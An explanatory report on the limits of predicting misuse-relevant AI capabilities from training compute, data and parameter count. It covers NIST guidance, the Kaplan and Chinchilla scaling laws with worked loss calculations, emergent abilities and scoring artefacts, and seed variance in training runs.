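# Why training compute, data volume and parameter count are weak predictors of which AI capabilities raise misuse risk

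## What a developer has to predict, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Developers measure the scale of a model by how much text it learned from, how many adjustable values it contains, and how much arithmetic its training took. As these three quantities grow, the model's average prediction error falls so regularly that developers can forecast it with a fitted formula, called a scaling law, before they pay for a large training run. Misuse risk, the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, is harder to forecast because it depends on particular skills, such as finding flaws in software or solving problems in a virology laboratory. Developers can predict those skills much less accurately from the same three quantities.

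In its draft voluntary guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that more data, compute or parameters often improve a model, and that these quantities can serve as rules of thumb. But it says they have "limited precision and an uncertain relationship" to capabilities and misuse risks.

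A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause serious harm. NIST's examples include making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets. A developer has to predict which of these abilities a model will have before the model exists, because much of the preparation has to start by then. Testing whether novices do better laboratory work with a model's help requires a laboratory, participants and scarce experts, and developing safeguards requires research. Security has the tightest deadline, since anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without the developer's monitoring. NIST therefore recommends that a developer whose safety plan relies on keeping a model confidential should build it only once the risk of theft is sufficiently low.

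NIST recommends that a developer start the forecast from "proxy models", models already in use whose capabilities are probably similar to those of the planned model. The developer uses these to draw up threat profiles that describe who might misuse the planned model, through which chain of tasks, with what help from the model, and to what harmful end. It then estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and matches safeguards to the capabilities it expects.

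OpenAI's experience with its model Astra in the summer of 2026 illustrates how discovering a dangerous capability late can disrupt a model's development. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability in its internal risk policy. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the past few days. A model meets that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level, and reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's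 development and release while it strengthened protections. Neither post includes a forecast from before training, so the case doesn't prove that a forecast failed, but it does show that OpenAI settled the question by testing a model it had already built.

### Compute, tokens and parameters

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. Developers measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as a multiplication. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Operations per second, the usual measure of a chip's performance, would then be the car's speed.

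A simple approximation ties the three quantities together:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backward through the network to work out how each parameter should change. This backward pass involves two calculations, each needing about as many operations as the forward pass, so OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), multiplies the two forward operations by three to get six. The calculation leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounted for less than 10% of the total compute in the models concerned.

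Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B closely match the formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used up to about 16,000 chips, each sustaining some 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the run would take about 67 days without interruptions. Figures for four older models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) fit the formula just as well.

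| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND, in FLOP | Reported FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ | 5.54 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ | 5.63 × 10²³ |
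| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The agreement is probably too close to count as independent evidence, since most of the reported totals seem to have been calculated with the same formula. The table is more useful for showing how poorly one number predicts the others. Gopher, LaMDA and Chinchilla used amounts of compute within about 3% of one another, yet Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and was trained on about a quarter as many tokens.

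Parameter count alone is even more misleading. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which *UberWeb* (2026) converts to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times the compute used to train GPT-3, which has about twenty times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B would also fall outside NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires "at least tens of billions of parameters".

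Comparing these quantities across models also requires conventions for counting them. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and *UberWeb* follows the usual practice of counting only the active ones in N. Tokens vary in length, and Meta's switch to a new vocabulary for Llama 3 raised the average from 3.17 to 3.94 characters of English per token, so a trillion tokens hold about 24% more English text. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of training compute typically cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out trial runs and everything done to the model afterwards, though some legal definitions include more.

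### Overall capability, particular skills and misuse risk

A developer needs different evidence to predict how capable a model will be overall, which particular things it will be able to do, and how much those things will add to misuse risk. Discussions of scale often conflate these three questions.

Overall capability is the easiest to predict. Developers track it with pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and models with lower loss tend to have higher average scores across many tasks.

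Particular skills are harder to predict than overall performance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the difference to that between daily weather and seasonal averages. Any one task makes up a tiny slice of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change fast while the average moves slowly. The paper also points out that a language model accepts any input, so nobody has a complete list of its skills, and some stay unknown until a user happens to ask for them. Better curves would not remove this difficulty, because a developer can forecast only the skills it has thought to name. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players then found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

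Misuse risk depends on people and circumstances as well as on what a model can do. NIST defines it by both the probability and the size of a harm. A model contributes to it through uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available to them. If a model answers most questions in a virology exam correctly, but a search engine and a textbook would help the same person just as much, the uplift is close to zero. NIST points out that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, that a model may help with only some of them, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model does. The same skill can also carry different risks depending on who uses it. A criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, and NIST would have the developer write a separate threat profile for each.

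Sources disagree somewhat about how much compute can still help with prediction. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* grants that capabilities do not rise smoothly with compute, but calls compute a reasonable basis for estimating a model's base capabilities and the associated risk. NIST is more doubtful. The two positions are compatible if they concern different uses of compute. Compute can help decide which of two models, one trained with 10²² FLOP and the other with 10²⁵, deserves a closer look. But a developer planning safeguards needs to know whether the larger model will write working attacks on software, and cannot determine that from compute alone.

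### A developer plans a model with ten times the compute

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which by the formula took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It plans a successor with ten times the compute, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and will increase parameters and data by the same factor. Because compute is proportional to their product, that factor is the square root of ten, about 3.16. The successor will therefore have about 316 billion parameters and train on about 6.32 trillion tokens.

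The plan is realistic, and would use about a third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. One of its methods pairs 280 billion parameters with 7.1 trillion tokens at 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the developer's choice. Another makes 280 billion parameters the best size only at about three times that compute, with 20.1 trillion tokens, so even the best split for a known amount of compute is somewhat uncertain.

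The developer can test how well its current model finds software flaws or troubleshoots virology experiments. It has only a plan for the next model, and getting from that plan to a statement about misuse risk takes five steps.

1. Forecast the loss from compute, parameters and tokens. A curve that fits past runs may bend once the developer extends it to a much larger one.
2. Convert the loss into scores on downstream tasks, which are specific tests of ability such as a set of virology questions. A score can sit near chance for several sizes of model and then climb, which leaves no earlier trend to extend.
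3. Correct for what the training data contain. The count of 6.32 trillion tokens is the same with or without virology papers and attack code, so two models with identical inputs on paper can differ in exactly the skills that matter.
4. Correct for post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, and for the tools it will have in use. Both can add skills at a small fraction of the original compute, sometimes long after the developer made its forecast.
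5. Translate the scores into misuse risk. A high score may bring a would-be attacker little uplift, and a low one may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do.

Meta's work on Llama 3 shows that part of this prediction can succeed. Before training the 405-billion-parameter model, the Llama Team forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The team trained small models with budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and related compute directly to the likelihood that a model assigned to the correct answers, without using the general loss. It then related that likelihood to the share of questions answered correctly, using the small models and the older Llama 2 family. The forecast extrapolated across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. Multiple-choice questions suit this method, though, because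 each has one known answer, and the likelihood of that answer can be measured even in a weak model. An open-ended attack on a computer network has no such answer to score, and the ARC forecast did not have to account for uplift.

NIST's proxy method leaves less to predict because it starts from an existing model. The developer would record what its 100-billion-parameter model can already do and how people misuse comparable models, then predict what the successor will add. Every step in the list still applies, but only to the difference between the two models. NIST advises the developer to judge its uncertainty by the size of that difference and by how complete the tests of the older model were. If the developer can't rule out that the new model will need stronger protection, NIST suggests measuring capabilities more often during development and planning a wider set of safeguards from the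 start.

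## Predicting average error from compute, data and parameters

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on the token that actually follows is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token, measured in nats. A probability of 37% gives a loss of about 1, 5% gives about 3, and 100% gives 0. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large sample of text.

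### Kaplan's laws and the case for larger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only the number of parameters or only the amount of data held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

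L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. The trends held over many orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them bending at the upper end, though they noted that the loss must level off eventually. The design of the network mattered much less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, so a forecast can start from parameter count, data volume and compute alone.

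The same fits implied that, as compute C increases, parameters should grow in proportion to C^0.73 and tokens in proportion to C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers did roughly that. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG spanned a threefold range in size, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

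### Why Chinchilla changed the advice

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise with more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the runs. They found that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten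 times the compute.

The DeepMind team attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and a model does best when the decline ends at roughly the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for about 130 billion tokens regardless of model size. Losses measured partway through such a run are worse than those from a run planned to stop at that point, which distorted the comparison between model size and data. Many of Kaplan's models also had under 100 million parameters. DeepMind found that the best achievable loss follows a slightly curved line as compute grows, so projections from models this small differ from projections from larger ones.

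DeepMind compared the two recommendations by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's optimum, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to DeepMind's. The smaller model reached a lower loss. The team then trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. On The Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and other text, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 subsets for which the team reported results.

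Two other differences may have affected the comparison. Chinchilla used a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, which improved results in smaller tests. Its training text was also four times as large, and so more likely to include some of the test passages. But the result agrees with the smaller runs, in which DeepMind varied size and data systematically.

### Working an example with the formula

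DeepMind's formula splits the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.052 and the data penalty is 0.251. Adding 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so its size penalty rises to 0.083 but its data penalty falls to 0.163, for a total of 1.94. Parameter count alone would wrongly predict a lower loss for Gopher. With these rounded token counts, Chinchilla uses about 17% more compute than Gopher, but using 17% more compute to train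 a model with Gopher's proportions would lower its predicted loss by less than 0.01.

The formula predicts a loss of 1.91 for the developer's current model and 1.85 for the planned successor with ten times the compute. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14.8% to 15.8%.

These constants have a problem, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. They obtained:

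L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind's fitting software stopped before it reached the best constants, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The original paper also reported error margins so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original constants also imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the new constants imply about 20.

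| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Developer's current model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Developer's planned model | 316 billion | 6.32 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |

Both sets of constants predict a lower average error for Chinchilla than for Gopher, though the re-estimate halves the gap. Both also predict that the planned model, with ten times the compute, will improve on the current one, by 0.065 under the original constants and 0.046 under the re-estimate. The two predictions of the planned model's error itself differ more, by 0.06, which is about as large as the improvement the original constants predict.

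A developer would fit its own constants from small runs rather than use either set, because the constants depend on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, and can check them against its current model. The table still shows how two fits to nearly the same experiments can diverge beyond the range of the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends, and not knowing the floor E adds uncertainty.

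### How well loss forecasts have held up

The best-known public success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's average error. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained by the same methods, where c corresponds to the floor E. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. It measured the error on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

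OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from smaller models that used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. This loose wording seems to mean that none used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In the published chart, GPT-4's actual loss fell on the fitted line. But OpenAI gave no numerical error and withheld the model's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company can check how close the forecast was.

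Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of a family of openly available models, reports a more recent forecast, which the project registered before its largest run. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. The forecast relied on 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. For a loss of about 2, that would be an error of 0.004, which is small compared with the gain that the developer in the example expects.

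*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law to DeepMind's 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters and used it to predict the 24 larger ones. The average error was 1.34%, and a more flexible curve reduced it to 0.79%. Even errors this small matter because loss changes slowly. On a loss of 2, an error of 1.34% is about 0.027, or some 40% of the improvement that the original constants predict for the developer's planned model.

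The choice of pilot runs can affect a forecast as much as the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares DeepMind's formula with a new one that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. With a full set of pilot runs from one collection of experiments, the two formulas had similar errors on the models furthest from those runs. With a reduced, L-shaped set, the error of DeepMind's formula quadrupled, while that of the new formula fell slightly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The best forecasts come from developers who kept their methods consistent from the pilot runs to the final one, and a change of data or training method can shift the curve.

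### What the average leaves out

Even a perfect loss forecast would leave the developer uncertain about particular skills, because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for only one token in 100,000, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The probability it gives to the right token has risen from about 5% to 37%, which is a large improvement. Yet the average loss falls by only:

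(3 − 1) / 100,000 = 0.00002

The total improvement predicted for the planned model, 0.065, is more than 3,000 times as large. Marin's error of 0.2%, which is excellent for a loss forecast, would be about 200 times as large. Even one token in 100,000 comes to about 63 million tokens in the planned model's training data. The developer could forecast the loss to three decimal places and still not know whether the model had learned the skill or made no progress on it.

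Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher varied widely between types of text and between subjects. Its prediction error, measured per byte of text, was about 16% lower than Gopher's on out-of-copyright books and 11% lower on code, but only about 3% lower on abstracts of medical papers. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, its average score was 7.6 percentage points higher. It scored 76% in computer security, compared with Gopher's 65%, and 54% in virology, compared with 47%. The two models scored the same in machine learning, and Chinchilla did worse in college mathematics, with 32% compared with 37%. Some of the subject tests are short, so a difference of a few points may be chance. But DeepMind could not have worked out which subjects would improve most from the two models' predicted losses, 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

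A developer can recover some of this detail by measuring the loss on each kind of text separately. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on the kind of web pages used in training. The loss on the other texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it improved in step with the loss on web pages. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) makes the comparison more systematically, using 255 models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. It separates the initial gap in performance between two kinds of text from any difference in how fast the model improves on them. Both approaches require a sample of text that represents the ability being measured. Wikipedia is easy to sample, but it is much less clear which text would show whether a model can carry out a long attack on a computer network.

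### How abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve

The rare-skill calculation shows that a sudden gain can disappear in the average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the smooth loss curve may consist entirely of such gains. Their theory assumes that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. In this theory, a network learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

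The smooth curve then follows from how often the quanta are useful. Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. The loss is low on tokens whose quantum the network has learned and high on the rest. After the network has learned the first n quanta, the excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining quanta, which is proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as a power law in N with exponent α. Each new quantum lowers the loss only slightly, and there are so many quanta that the overall curve looks smooth.

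The theory gives a rough idea of what the developer's planned tenfold increase in compute would add. With about 3.16 times as many parameters, the planned model could hold 3.16 times as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in real language models, which implies that the rarest of these quanta would be useful about 3.5 times less often than the rarest the current model has learned. Training data imposes a similar limit. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, 3.16 times as many tokens let it learn quanta that are 3.16 times rarer. The planned model would therefore acquire skills roughly three times as rare as its predecessor's rarest, but the developer could not tell from the loss forecast which skills those would be.

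The clearest support comes from an experiment in which Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even, and some puzzles appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell along a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but only on data designed to have the structure that the theory assumes.

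The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across seven Pythia models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss dropped suddenly at one size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain the second pattern only by assuming that many quanta contribute to the same prediction. Some of the apparent jumps may also be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

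The researchers then looked for the quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would change its parameters in similar ways. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group sizes would follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but not a strong test of it.

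The theory also predicts that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller. This prediction does not fit the measurements well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters would imply 0.071 for data, but the measured value was 0.095. The re-estimated Chinchilla exponent for data is also higher than predicted, at 0.37 rather than 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that the theory is accurate for parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

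If the theory is even partly right, a developer could forecast a skill by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. The developer would then focus more on what the tokens contain than on how many there are, and would also need to know which quanta a task depends on. A task would improve abruptly if it relies on one quantum, or on several that networks learn at about the same scale. It would improve gradually if networks learn its quanta at widely different scales, though the loss curve could look the same in both cases.

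## Why a single task is harder to predict than the average

After forecasting the loss, a developer has to convert it into a score on a particular test. This is easy when scores rise steadily from small models to large ones, because the developer can extend the trend. But on many tests, scores stay flat and then climb, fall before they rise, or differ between training runs that used the same inputs.

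### Abilities that appear late

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above chance. The paper plots eight examples against training compute, using results from five model families. On one test, of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until about 10²³ FLOP, five times as much, so a threshold found in one family may not hold in another.

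The training compute needed to beat chance also differed between tasks. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models stayed at chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a broadly similar model with 540 billion parameters, then beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the earlier results did not show a permanent limit.

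The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers did improve even among small models whose scores were flat, but it did not indicate at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent and the answer counts only when every token is right, then:

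accuracy = p^L

As the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly, accuracy, which requires all L tokens in the answer to be right, stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls steadily over the same range.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. When only exact matches counted, accuracy on longer answers jumped abruptly as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, performance improved smoothly. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models did slightly better than chance. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a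 test of 100 questions.

The pattern was widespread in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact matching or marking a multiple-choice answer right or wrong. This is good evidence that scoring produces many apparent jumps, though not necessarily all of them, and the paper says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. The formula is also approximate, because errors on different tokens are not independent.

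The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 steps, each of which has to succeed.

| Success rate per step | Average number of steps done correctly | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |

The average number of correct steps rises by fewer than four from the first row to the last, but the model's chance of finishing the task rises from about one in 87 to two in three.

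### Does a smooth cause make the jump harmless?

According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Schaeffer suggested that the work could perhaps end the concern about unpredictable emergent capabilities. This has some merit for forecasting, because a developer that measures individual steps can see progress well before the model completes the whole task.

If an attack on a computer network needs 20 steps, an attacker whose tool completes only 16 of them has not stolen anything. Giving partial credit for completed steps provides the developer with a better trend to extrapolate, but an all-or-nothing score is closer to the harm the developer wants to prevent. That harm could rise suddenly even if every underlying skill had improved gradually.

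The developer therefore has to forecast the success rate per step and convert it into a chance of completing the attack, which magnifies errors. If the developer predicts 95% per step, give or take two percentage points, the chance of completing all 20 steps could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

Real attacks also depart from the formula. If one step succeeds only 10% of the time, the whole attack can't succeed more often than that, however good the model is at the other 19. If the attacker can notice each failure and retry that step once, a success rate of 80% per step becomes 96%, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 1% to 44%. But a second attempt may be impossible if the first one alerts the defenders. A skilled attacker might also carry out the steps that the model can't. The developer needs to know which of these conditions apply, but can't learn this from the model's loss.

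All-or-nothing scoring may be hiding progress if the overall score is close to zero but partial credit, or the probability of the correct answer, is rising. Forecasters can also check by testing shorter versions of the task. A model with an 80% success rate per step would complete a 20-step task only about 1% of the time, but it would complete a five-step version about 33% of the time, which is easy to measure. If success falls by a roughly constant factor with each added step, the developer can expect the long task to fit the same pattern.

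### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already raised the objection about scoring and called it an incomplete explanation. Several of its examples were classification tasks, in which the model picks one answer and doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that marking such an answer right or wrong also creates a sharp cutoff. When they instead scored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from 100% for the right option and 0% for the others, the jumps disappeared.

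A smooth curve can still be hard to predict, however. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score to find where the connection with compute weakens. The calculation has four stages:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
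2. Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, so that their shares add up to 100%.
4. Mark the question correct if the right option has the largest share. Accuracy is the proportion of questions marked correct.

The researchers used twelve benchmarks and five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), none larger than 13 billion parameters. Many of the data points came from snapshots saved partway through training. For every question, they measured how closely the result at each stage tracked compute, on a scale where 1 means more compute always went with a better result.

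On ARC Challenge, the set of science questions Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage did not change the ranking of the models. At the third stage, the proportion fell to about 40%, and the fourth stage weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The third stage makes prediction harder because whether a model gets a question right depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong answers, but gets it wrong if it puts the whole 60% on one of them.

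A larger model can get a question wrong that a smaller model got right, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and each of three wrong answers 0.5%, with the rest going to text outside the four options. The right answer has 40% of the probability shared by the options, more than any other, so the question counts as correct. A larger model, which has learned what a plausible answer looks like, gives the right answer 20%, one tempting wrong answer 30%, and the other two 5% each. The right answer's probability has risen twentyfold, but its share has fallen to 33%, below the tempting answer's 50%, so the question counts as wrong.

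In the real models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together. But among questions whose right answers had similar probabilities, the probabilities of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these differences do not cancel out over a whole test, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is almost as probable as the right one. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because that score also depends on the shares from the third stage.

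Meta's fairly accurate forecast for ARC Challenge suggests that the problem does not always prevent accurate prediction. However, Meta forecast the score on the whole test, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations on single questions and did not try to forecast a larger model's performance. Their result explains why a conversion from probability to accuracy may not carry over to a new test or model family, but it does not show how large the error will be.

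To detect this problem, a developer has to save the probability of every answer option, not just the final scores. One warning sign is that the most probable wrong answer gains probability as fast as the right one when compute increases. The problem probably affects questions with wrong options written by experts, as in a demanding virology test, more than questions with obviously wrong options.

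### Chance in the training run

Two training runs with the same compute, parameter count and data can produce models with different levels of skill, because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, determines the initial values of the parameters and often the order of the training data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times to study how much the random seed matters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In one experiment, they taught networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. Plotting one run per size could therefore show either a sudden jump or a steady rise in performance, depending on the seeds.

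As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The proportion of successful runs, which the researchers defined as those with over 20% accuracy, rose much more gradually. No network below a minimum size learned to handle longer sums, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer that saw its only small model fail might wrongly conclude that models of that size can't learn the skill.

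Repeating a full training run many times is too expensive for large models, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of its final layers with random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group still scored near zero while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above the guessing level. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU data.

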